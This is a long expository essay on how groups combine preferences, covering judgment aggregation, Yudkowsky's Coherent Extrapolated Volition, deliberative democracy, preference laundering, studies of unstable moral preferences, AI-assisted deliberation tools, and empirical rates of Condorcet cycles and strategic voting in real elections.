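Pettit's argument and the fixed rules assume honest votes. Suppose the three judges use premise-based voting and care mainly about the verdict. Judge 1 thinks there was a valid contract but wants the defendant found not liable. If she falsely denies the contract, the court finds that there was none, and the defendant is not liable. If Judge 2 also falsely denies the breach, the court finds neither a contract nor a breach, although two of the three judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach. The court's judgments are consistent, but the public can no longer learn from them what the judges think.

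A vote on liability alone would give no judge a reason to lie. Premise-based voting also gives them no reason to lie if they care about getting each premise right. The straw vote is more open to manipulation than either, because members see a provisional result before they vote again. A member of the first wing who wants to end the defence promise could keep opposing cuts until the others gave way, and nobody could tell whether that opposition was sincere.

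Some philosophers dispute that such a group is an agent in its own right. If a group makes one member its spokesperson, its members still seem to do everything the group does, and talk of a group mind adds nothing. Pettit's best cases are those in which the group's judgment differs from its members', such as the sacrifice that all three employees oppose. But only the employees can make the sacrifice, and each of them thinks it is a mistake, so Pettit has to explain why any of them should act on the group's judgment instead of her own.

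One reason for a group to be consistent is that other people rely on what it says. A lower court has to be able to follow a higher court's reasons, and a lender has to know whether a company stands by last year's promises. This reason doesn't depend on whether the court or the company has a mind. Pettit (2023) goes further and counts the bodies that rule over societies and represent them abroad as group agents too. That is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's view of society, but a parliament could keep its budget consistent without anyone resolving the disagreement.

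### What people would want if they knew more

In Pettit's procedure, people reconsider what they have said. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a system that would work out the results of such reconsideration for everyone. This was his proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could make it pursue any aim they chose. The AI would first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had matured further together. It would then act where these wishes agreed.

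His simplest example shows why he thought raw reports were inadequate. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. A voting rule can only act on Fred's request, because it doesn't receive his reason for making it.

In other cases, supplying a missing fact is not enough. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. He actually hates Steve, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the decision once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants. The system would need to understand how Fred's motives, beliefs and hopes for himself relate to one another, and how they would change.

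Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong in such predictions. *Spread* means that a person might come to want any of several things. *Muddle* means that her wishes contradict one another, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and demand one if she didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her as she is now.

The system would weigh predicted wishes by how strong and clear they are, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody now understands, may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may be no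 reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

A lookup table of ballots could not do this, because the inputs would be detailed models of people's minds and the system would have to predict how those people would change and influence one another. Yudkowsky wrote that for ordinary programming the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The rule would not stay fixed either. Its first version could work out what procedure people would want instead and then replace itself, which would make it a second-order rule, able to change its own content. On the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky objected to describing the system as an independent AI serving an external collective will. He thought that if the system worked, the collective will would itself be deciding what the AI's code should be. Even so, the system has goals and can change its rule, so it is an agent.

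According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. One reason was that he had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a good place to live. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, presents the proposal as an aim for a project that already knows how to make an AI pursue complicated goals, and recommends first building a system with a more limited task.

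### Disagreement that remains

One of the two main problems LessWrong Wiki lists for the proposal is that people might still disagree after they had learned everything relevant. Arbital's answer is that the AI should act only where people's predicted wishes agree. It should prevent humanity's destruction, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should not choose pizza toppings, because people would want different ones. This works for pizza, where no joint decision is needed. But it has the same drawback as requiring a supermajority: a council that has to choose between a park and a school for a vacant lot gets no decision when people disagree.

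When people's wishes conflict and the system must act, it needs a way to combine them. One suggestion came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a parliament in which delegates for different moral theories bargain. If they fail to agree, a delegate chosen at random decides everything. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg showed what can go wrong if people bargain over their wishes in this way. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that each of the others would lose 100 units of utility if one of the 1 per cent decided and gain 1 unit if one of the others did. Without a deal, each of the others expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Getting nothing would be better for them, so the 1 per cent can demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random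 draw as a starting point.

Yudkowsky considered that even without bargaining, 80 per cent of people might vote, after extrapolation, to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a list of rights because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. Arbital suggests using the predicted wishes of the people who built the system to approve or reject the result. If they reject it, a second attempt would leave out any part of people's predicted wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. But this gives the builders a veto that other people lack, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

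Somebody could also inspect the result before the system acted on it. Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge and limited the role to a single yes-or-no decision. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system, their judge might have rejected a good future because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. A judge who can approve only futures she already likes adds little to a vote. But if nobody had checked the result, a programming error might have destroyed the Greeks before they noticed it.

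Even if the predictions are right, there is a further problem of legitimacy. Yudkowsky warned that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protested. He thought an AI could go further because it would not share the human tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their supposed good. But Fred cannot check whether the AI lacks that tendency, and the AI would not try to convince him. Yudkowsky guessed that arguing with people, or even showing them its reasoning, would harm them, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. By contrast, a defendant who loses before the three judges can read their reasons and appeal.

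## The view that preferences must first be tested by reasons

Theorists of deliberative democracy share Yudkowsky's view that unexamined wants are a poor basis for collective decisions, but they think people should examine their wants themselves, by giving reasons to those who disagree. On this view, a voting rule that counts unexamined preferences uses the wrong input, and even an accurate count gives the losers little reason to accept the result.

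### The market and the forum

In *The Market and the Forum*, Jon Elster (1986) argued that social choice theory treats voters like shoppers. A shopper may choose alone and without explanation as long as her choice affects only herself. But a vote also affects other people, who may fairly object if it comes from spite or from a wish to have more than everyone else. He therefore thought that behaviour suited to a market is out of place in a forum, where people decide in public what to do together.

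This objection doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Elster, like Sen, attributed the impossibility theorems largely to how little information rankings contain, but he thought that a system with comparable utilities would still have the wrong input. Such a system could stop neighbours from dumping rubbish in one another's gardens, because it would count the victims' losses, but it couldn't stop them from leaving the rubbish to people who are not yet born.

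The alternative he examined comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted politics to change preferences through public debate. A councillor who wants a vacant lot turned into a park because she lives next to it can't give that reason in public, so she has to say why a park would be good for the town. At first she may not mean it. Over time, according to the theory, people who keep appealing to the common good come to care about it. If debate did this completely, everyone would agree, and no rule for combining preferences would be needed.

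### Adaptive preferences

Elster's best-known example of a preference that should not simply be counted is the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Under a rule based only on his preferences, keeping the grapes from him is no loss, but he dislikes them only because he expected not to get them. Preferences that people have fitted to what they think possible are called *adaptive preferences*.

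Suppose a village of nine has a college that has never admitted women. The five women have come to believe that study is not for them, since wanting it would only have made them unhappy. If the village votes on whether to admit women, all nine vote no. Majority rule counts the nine votes equally and follows their unanimous preference, and adding up utilities could well give the same answer. But the exclusion produced the women's votes, so their votes cannot justify continuing it.

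*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. A fixed rule that receives only rankings can't treat the two cases differently.

Autonomous preferences are also hard to define. Elster admitted that he could not do it and could only list some ways in which preferences fail to be autonomous, such as conforming to other people, rebelling against them, or wanting something only because it is new. The desire for forbidden fruit is a further difficulty, because someone who wants a thing only while she can't have it will not be satisfied if the group gives it to her.

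### Goodin's filters

Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, proposed that a group should filter out some preferences before adding them up. He starts from the premise that utilities alone do not distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from that of indulging a sadist. If eight people would each gain one unit of utility from humiliating a ninth, who would lose five, the humiliation would raise total utility by three.

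The usual remedy, which Goodin calls an *output filter*, is to give the ninth person a right that forbids this result. An *input filter* would instead leave the eight units of malice out of the sum. Goodin prefers input filters partly because a group shows someone disrespect when it counts the pleasure others would take in degrading him, even if it then forbids them to do it. A ban also doesn't stop the malice from affecting other decisions. If the same nine people must choose between two sites for a rubbish tip, the eight may pick the worse site because it is next to the ninth person's house.

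A non-agentic system can readily apply an output filter, which requires only a list of forbidden results. An input filter is much harder to apply because the system must distinguish a vote cast out of spite from an identical vote cast by someone who thinks the site is cheaper. To do this, it needs people's reasons as well as their votes.

To avoid imposing anyone else's values, Goodin looked within people's own preferences for grounds to discount some of them. Someone may have chosen without knowing a relevant fact. A smoker may wish she did not want cigarettes. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying healthy. People may also agree to give up their preferences about one another's private lives if everyone else does too. His last ground, which he took from Harsanyi, applies to the sadists. We count other people's preferences because we sympathise with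 them, and sympathy can't require us to help someone cause needless suffering.

Goodin thought people do much of this filtering themselves when they decide things together. He cites anthropologists who watched Thai villagers vote on public works. The villagers often voted differently from how they had said they would, and the good of the community mattered more to them as the discussion went on. He would let officials filter the preferences that survive and answer to the voters afterwards, but the voters would then be judging the officials by unfiltered preferences.

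Critics doubt that a person's own preferences can supply all the grounds for filtering them. Edelman and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and that preferences do not settle this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from the standard theory of rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred without them. This approach assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, hidden by psychological errors. If there is no such agent, anyone who claims to recover a person's real preferences by filtering is partly inventing them. Filtering is much easier to justify for the smoker, who says she wishes she could stop, than for the driver, who has expressed no such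 wish.

### Answers that change

People may not have settled preferences to filter. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, most of them about random pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

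In the larger of two studies, 82 people signed up and 52 answered at least half of the questions. Three of the six repeated pairs of patients were meant to be easy and three hard. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. The second would gain twenty years, has no dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

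People gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the hard pairs. The lowest possible score was 50 per cent. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants with usable data and simpler patient profiles, people gave their usual answer 90 to 95 per cent of the time on the three harder pairs.

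Haste does not seem to cause these changes. On the pair described above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated from each person's other answers how much weight they gave each feature. Answers to the hard pairs changed more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

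The study did not look at group decisions, but one can estimate how such changes would affect a vote. Suppose 53 people out of 100 usually favour the first patient, and each person independently has a 13% chance of departing from their usual answer on any given day. The first patient then gets about 52 votes on average, but the second wins about one time in five. With 10,000 people split the same way, the second would almost never win. Random changes are therefore a much bigger problem for a hospital committee than for a national vote.

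This reassurance fails if people change in the same direction. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version in which 404 of the 1,410 participants completed at least three sessions. These 404 changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, while others seemed to change at random.

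A person who stops considering a feature during a survey may have decided that it is morally irrelevant, or she may just be tired. Only the first change deserves respect, and Keswani and colleagues say that records of choices are poorly suited to telling the two apart. Asking for reasons might help. But *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. If the wording of a question can shape preferences, so can a discussion, and its organisers have more opportunities to influence the result than a ballot's designer does.

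### Agreeing on norms for a role

Developers often try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values by collecting and combining people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking of preferences leaves these out. Someone may rank honesty above politeness because honesty makes trust possible, but her ranking contains only the order.

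The numbers can also be evidence about a different question from the one that matters. In one of their examples, a developer asks people whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence about what they would enjoy but poor evidence about whether the model should write the stories, because nobody asked them to consider the copyright holders. In another example, most raters judging the harmfulness of a system's outputs do not notice a particular kind of insult, so counting all ratings equally produces a system that keeps giving the insult.

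Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the standards that fit its role, instead of combining their preferences. A general assistant, for instance, should respect the values of the person it helps, admit when it does not know what she wants, and refuse to harm others for her. They draw on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Copyright holders could reasonably reject a principle that let others copy their work without asking, so they might get a veto despite being a small minority.

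The same idea could apply to allocating kidneys. In one of the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, participants saw how many serious crimes each patient had committed, and a system trained on their answers might learn to count crimes against a patient. People negotiating over what a hospital owes its patients might agree that doctors should not punish anyone, and leave crimes out. If a kidney then went to someone with more years to gain, the patient who was passed over would have a reason she could discuss and perhaps accept, which is much better than being told that most people surveyed preferred the other patient.

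Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to using a simple formula to apply standards once people have agreed on them. They treat aggregation rules as parts of a decision procedure and expressed preferences as information about what people care about, but they deny that the combined preferences are themselves the goal.

### The count after the discussion

Elster, who was largely sympathetic to Habermas, pointed out that discussions have a time limit, which is often tighter when more is at stake. If people still disagree when the time runs out, someone has to count votes. Discussion can therefore supplement the aggregation of preferences but can't replace it.

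The point is more serious for large groups. If a million people each spoke for one minute, it would take almost two years without a break. They could send representatives, but they would need one rule to choose them and another to settle their disagreements. Requiring unanimity is also a rule, and it gives everyone a veto. Reasonable people may even disagree about who could reasonably reject a principle. The copyright holders' veto depends on someone having decided to count their objection but not readers' objections to the veto.

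Some supporters of organised discussion accept that it still leaves a need for an aggregation rule. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose to represent "the will of humanity" as a table with a row for every person and a column for every statement about the future. Each cell records how well the statement fits that person's considered wishes. Turning the table into a single decision requires an aggregation function, and they take no firm position on which one to use. All the difficulties of Arrow's theorem and of comparing utilities could return at that step.

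Negotiated norms still improve on simply counting votes. They can remove some options and considerations before the vote, and they give the losers reasons that concern the decision itself.

Elster also warned that discussion can make the input worse. The people with the time and confidence to take part are disproportionately well off. Members of a group can reinforce one another's mistakes, whereas the errors of people who decide privately may partly cancel out. The same problem arises in Condorcet's jury theorem when votes are not independent. People may also adopt the majority's view because it is the majority's, so Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. Finally, people can sincerely believe in whichever theory of the common good benefits them. For example, the councillor who lives next to the vacant lot may find the research on the health benefits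 of parks more convincing than the other councillors do.

### What discussion does to the ballots

Whether discussion helps or harms is partly an empirical question. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied it in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), with data from deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again.

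The study measured how close people's rankings were to being single-peaked, since Black had shown that majorities cannot cycle when rankings are single-peaked. The score is the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked on the same ordering of the options along a line. The nine ballots that this report used to compare voting rules score 100 per cent with B in the middle. The three rankings in Condorcet's cycle score two thirds, which is the lowest possible score with three options, because there is always an option that no more than a third of people rank last, and that option can go in the middle.

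The scores generally rose after discussion, and they rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Discussion therefore seems to make cycles less likely, even though it did not generally increase agreement on which option was best.

Comparing the same people before and after can't easily separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing material. The organisers also chose the options and the information. More importantly for this view, single-peaked preferences need not be well-founded. The villagers with the college all agreed, so their votes could not have cycled, but the women's preferences were still a product of their exclusion.

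Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different kind of help, a system they named the Habermas Machine, in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a Condorcet rule, then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

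The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and the groups were less divided on the issues afterwards. A virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample produced similar results.

A preference of 56 per cent is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would mean no difference. The machine does not check facts, and the members exchange written opinions only through it, so they never have to answer one another. Endorsing a statement is also easier than making a decision. Three councillors might all approve a text saying the vacant lot should serve families and be affordable, but they would still have to choose between a park, a garage and a school.

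Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe a later system by Sara Fish and colleagues that extends the approach by producing a set of statements, so that sizeable minorities get one of their own. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Systems of this kind can add options that more people like, whereas classical aggregation rules can only choose from a fixed list. But a set of statements describes opinion and is not yet a law. Other projects have trained language models to predict how individuals would judge policies, so that the models could stand in for people in a collective decision. One of these projects used survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election.

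### Parts of democracy that a machine should not take over

Lazar and Manuali think that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, because some parts of the democratic process have value apart from their results. Even if a machine wrote exactly the statement that a group would have reached by talking, the group's members would have missed the chance to hear one another out and answer objections in person. They add that people who are unequal in power and disagree deeply need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, and should not be tempted to replace those procedures. They are more hopeful about using language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

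Elster gives a reason to be careful with the first part of this argument. He thought taking part in politics can educate people and give them self-respect, but only as a by-product of trying to decide something, so a discussion held for its own sake would not have these benefits. His point is also an objection to the machine, because a discussion has little serious purpose if a model's predictions have already settled the outcome.

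The objection applies much less to an ordinary vote count. Few people value adding up ballots for its own sake, and a group loses no discussion by having a program do it. A count is also easy to check, since a councillor who loses under the Schulze method can work out the winner again from the ballots. If the rule had used predicted rankings, she could still repeat the calculation, but she would be working from predictions instead of ballots that people had cast.

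## How often voting rules fail in practice

Arrow's theorem shows that every ranking rule can fail, but not how often. People who think a fair voting rule is enough can treat rare failures like tied votes, a nuisance that sometimes calls for a tie-break. But if failures are common, Riker had good reason to distrust election results. Three kinds of failure may differ in frequency: a group may have no Condorcet winner, reasonable rules may pick different winners from the same ballots, and voters may gain by misreporting their preferences.

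### Cycles under random rankings

Theorists often estimate the chance of a cycle by assuming that people fill in their ballots at random, as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) does. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With three voters and three options, there are 6³ = 216 possible combinations of ballots, 12 of which produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6 per cent.

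If a large number of voters each rank three candidates, A, B and C, at random, the chance of a majority cycle is about 8.8 per cent. About two thirds of the voters rank A first or last, which moves A's margins over B and C in the same direction. The other third rank A in the middle, which moves the margins in opposite directions. The correlation between the two margins is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With many voters the margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution, so the chance that A wins both contests is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. B and C have the same chance, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2 per cent of the time and a cycle otherwise.

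More options make cycles much more likely. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) simulated elections with 75 voters who rated the options at random. There was no Condorcet winner in 2,595 of 10,000 trials with five options, and in 8,082 of 10,000 with forty.

Real electorates are not this evenly balanced. If a million people voted at random, about two thirds of head-to-head contests would be decided by fewer than 1,000 votes, because nothing would favour either side. The 8.8 per cent figure depends on that perfect balance. If 51 per cent of people tend to prefer A to B and 51 per cent tend to prefer A to C, a million voters will almost certainly make A the Condorcet winner. If instead each of the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle attracts 17 per cent of people and each of the other three attracts 16⅓ per cent, a million voters will almost certainly produce a cycle. The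 frequency of cycles therefore depends on which way real opinions lean, which we can learn only from ballots.

### Cycles on real ballots

Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, counted 25 cycles in 265 elections from earlier studies, or 9.4 per cent. This rate is close to the figure for random rankings only by coincidence, and it is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) still concluded that there was too little research to know how common cycles are.

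Much larger collections of ballots now exist. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four of them.

| Ballots | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly local and state offices | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The first three rows add up to 16 of 1,936 elections, or 0.8 per cent. Most Scottish wards elect several councillors, so it also matters whether there is a clear group of winners. According to *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023), only 18 of 1,079 Scottish elections had no such group of the right size.

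The online polls look far worse, with no Condorcet winner in 26 per cent of them. The polls that did have one averaged only 33 ballots for nine options, and with so few ballots many head-to-head contests end in a tie. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from other cases in a varied collection of rankings, some of them from sports. One option beat all the others in 86 per cent of cases, and in another 8 per cent at least one option beat or tied with all the others. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to at least one other. That share was 35 per cent for rankings of cities, so cycles can be common when the things ranked differ in many unrelated ways.

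One of the two American exceptions is the 2021 Minneapolis city council election in Ward 2. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the ballots for the three leading candidates, which can be used to work out the head-to-head results.

| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| Arab against Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 |
| Gordon against Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 |
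| Worlobah against Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 |

Instant runoff eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 19 votes. If ten of Worlobah's supporters in that final round had preferred Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. A cycle this narrow is close to a three-way tie, and it may depend on who happened to vote. In the simulations in *Minimax is the best electoral system after all*, small random errors in people's ratings often created a cycle where there had been none.

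Even rules designed for cycles can disagree here. One approach is to ignore the weakest majority, which could mean the one with the smallest margin or the one with the fewest votes on the winning side. Worlobah's majority over Arab has the smallest margin, and ignoring it makes Arab the winner. Gordon's majority over Worlobah has the fewest winning votes, 3,708, and ignoring it makes Worlobah the winner. The two measures would agree if everyone had ranked all three candidates, but many people ranked only one.

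These counts greatly weaken Arrow's reply to Buchanan about the order of the votes. If voters are honest, the order affects the outcome only when there is no Condorcet winner, and elections for public office nearly always have one.

### Elections in which the rules disagree

A Condorcet winner can lose the election. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, voters ranked the final three candidates as follows:

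| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,043 | Kiss | Montroll | Wright |
| 371 | Kiss | Wright | Montroll |
| 568 | Kiss | – | – |
| 1,332 | Montroll | Kiss | Wright |
| 767 | Montroll | Wright | Kiss |
| 455 | Montroll | – | – |
| 495 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll |
| 1,513 | Wright | Montroll | Kiss |
| 1,289 | Wright | – | – |

Wright had the most first choices, 3,297, and would have won under plurality. Instant runoff eliminated Montroll, who had the fewest, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll would have won head to head against both Kiss, by 4,067 to 3,477, and Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668. So each of the three would have won under a respectable rule, as Riker warned could happen. The city repealed instant runoff after this election but was using ranked ballots again by 2023.

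With three candidates, instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first choices, since a Condorcet winner who reaches the final round wins it. Graham-Squire and McCune studied 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. Of the 181 that had a Condorcet winner, instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in two, Burlington and a 2022 election in Alaska. This is a stricter test than counting all elections, because a candidate with a majority of first choices wins under plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet method. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 elections and also finds that instant runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always agree.

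Other pairs of rules disagree more often. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections. The versions differ in how many points they give for each place and how they treat incomplete ballots. All five picked the same winner in 384 of the elections. Depending on the version, they failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of the 419 elections that had one. In a 2022 election for the Alaska House, a candidate with 52 per cent of the first choices would have lost under two of the versions. Fox and Bruyns also cite an earlier study in which plurality and one version of Borda agreed about 76 per cent of the time.

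Choosing plurality over a rule that uses full rankings can therefore change the winner fairly often, but choosing instant runoff over a Condorcet method rarely does. Earlier simulations had suggested a larger difference between instant runoff and Condorcet methods, with Condorcet methods electing much more moderate candidates. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated such simulations with data from a large American survey, and most of the difference disappeared once some simulated voters left candidates unranked. More than 99 per cent of their simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, but this is weak evidence that cycles are rare, because the simulations placed voters and candidates on a single line from left to right, which makes cycles unlikely.

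### Opportunities to gain by misreporting

The Alaska election was a special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. The Democrat Mary Peltola had about 76,000 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 59,000 and 54,000. Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin. But Begich would have beaten either of them head to head. About 34,000 people had ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. If 5,400 of them had stayed at home or falsely put Begich first, the count would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would have won.

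Graham-Squire and McCune found that in 3.8 per cent of their 182 elections, some group of voters could have gained by moving a compromise candidate to the top of their ballots. Fox and Bruyns found a rate of 10 to 20 per cent for the five versions of the Borda count. Under four of those versions, voters in 12 to 47 per cent of elections could also have gained by leaving candidates off their ballots. The highest figure is for a version that gives unranked candidates no points but still gives the first choice full points, which rewards voters for naming only their favourite.

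Most of these opportunities to vote strategically would be very hard to use. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, McCarthy beat Bunney in the final round after Goings came third. Some of Bunney's supporters preferred Goings to McCarthy and could have elected Goings by ranking him first. At least 14,792 of them would have had to do this, but no more than 26,481, because otherwise Bunney would have been eliminated instead of McCarthy, and McCarthy would have beaten Goings. Nobody could have known these limits before the count.

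The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a single voter who can gain by lying, whereas these figures are for groups of hundreds or thousands of voters. In a large election, one person's ballot almost never changes the result.

### How many people do it

Opportunities to manipulate an election matter only if voters take them. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe (2013) estimated from the results of a Japanese general election that 63 to 85 per cent of voters were strategic, meaning they considered whether their vote could affect the result. But only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. The two findings are compatible because a strategic voter whose favourite is a leading candidate has no reason to vote for anyone else.

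How often people vote strategically also seems to depend on the voting rule. In *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010) held laboratory elections and set each person's preferences by paying them different amounts for different winners. People generally voted strategically under plurality and approval voting, where it is easy to work out how, but mostly voted honestly under instant runoff.

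Alaska's November 2022 election was close to a natural test of whether voters would react strategically, because the same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who got less than 2 per cent. Begich's and Palin's supporters now had excellent information about how others would vote, yet Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that few people reacted strategically. The result is suggestive, but turnout also changed, and Peltola had gained enough support to become the Condorcet winner, so switching from Palin to Begich would no longer have elected him.

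Members of a small committee have more reason to misreport their preferences, since one vote often matters and they know one another's views. They may also have help from software. In the experiments of *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024), a neural network receives one voter's preferences and incomplete information about the other votes, and learns which ballot to submit. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) summarises the results, reporting that large enough networks learned to gain under every rule examined, even when given only which option beat which. They exploited the Borda count far more successfully than instant runoff. The experiments measure what a voter could gain with such a tool, and committee members may behave very differently.

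### Computing the winner

For most rules, finding the winner is easy. A program can count plurality votes, Borda scores and pairwise majorities in one pass through the ballots. With twenty options, there are 190 pairs to compare, and instant runoff needs at most 19 rounds. An ordinary laptop can do any of this for a city election in seconds.

The *Kemeny rule* is much harder to compute. It chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots, and the option at the top wins. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. A better method finds the best order for each subset of the options, starting with the smallest, and twenty options have only about a million subsets. But each further option doubles that number, so forty options have about a trillion.

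Cycles make the Kemeny ranking hard to compute. If the majority preferences form a ranking, that ranking is the Kemeny ranking. If there are several overlapping cycles, the Kemeny ranking must go against at least one majority in each, and reversing one majority may break many cycles at once. A program that handles each cycle separately can therefore miss the best solution.

Dodgson's method has a similar problem. It picks the option that needs the fewest swaps to become the Condorcet winner. Moving an option up three places on one ballot takes three swaps and gains it a vote against three rivals, some of which it may already beat. Whether the move is worth making depends on which swaps are made on all the other ballots.

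Computer scientists have proved that both problems are *NP-hard*, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also provide fast solutions to many other problems for which none is known. This result concerns the worst cases. When there is a Condorcet winner, it wins under both rules and no search is needed. Even with a cycle, an election with seven candidates would cause little trouble because it has only 5,040 possible rankings. The difficulty matters more in research. For example, *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) left both rules out of a simulation of 100,000 ten-candidate elections because the computations would have been too complex.

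Approximations are no substitute for an exact count in a real election, because a candidate who lost because of one could justifiably demand a proper count. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* describes neural networks that predicted Borda winners with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but reached at most 85 per cent for Kemeny and 89 per cent for Dodgson.

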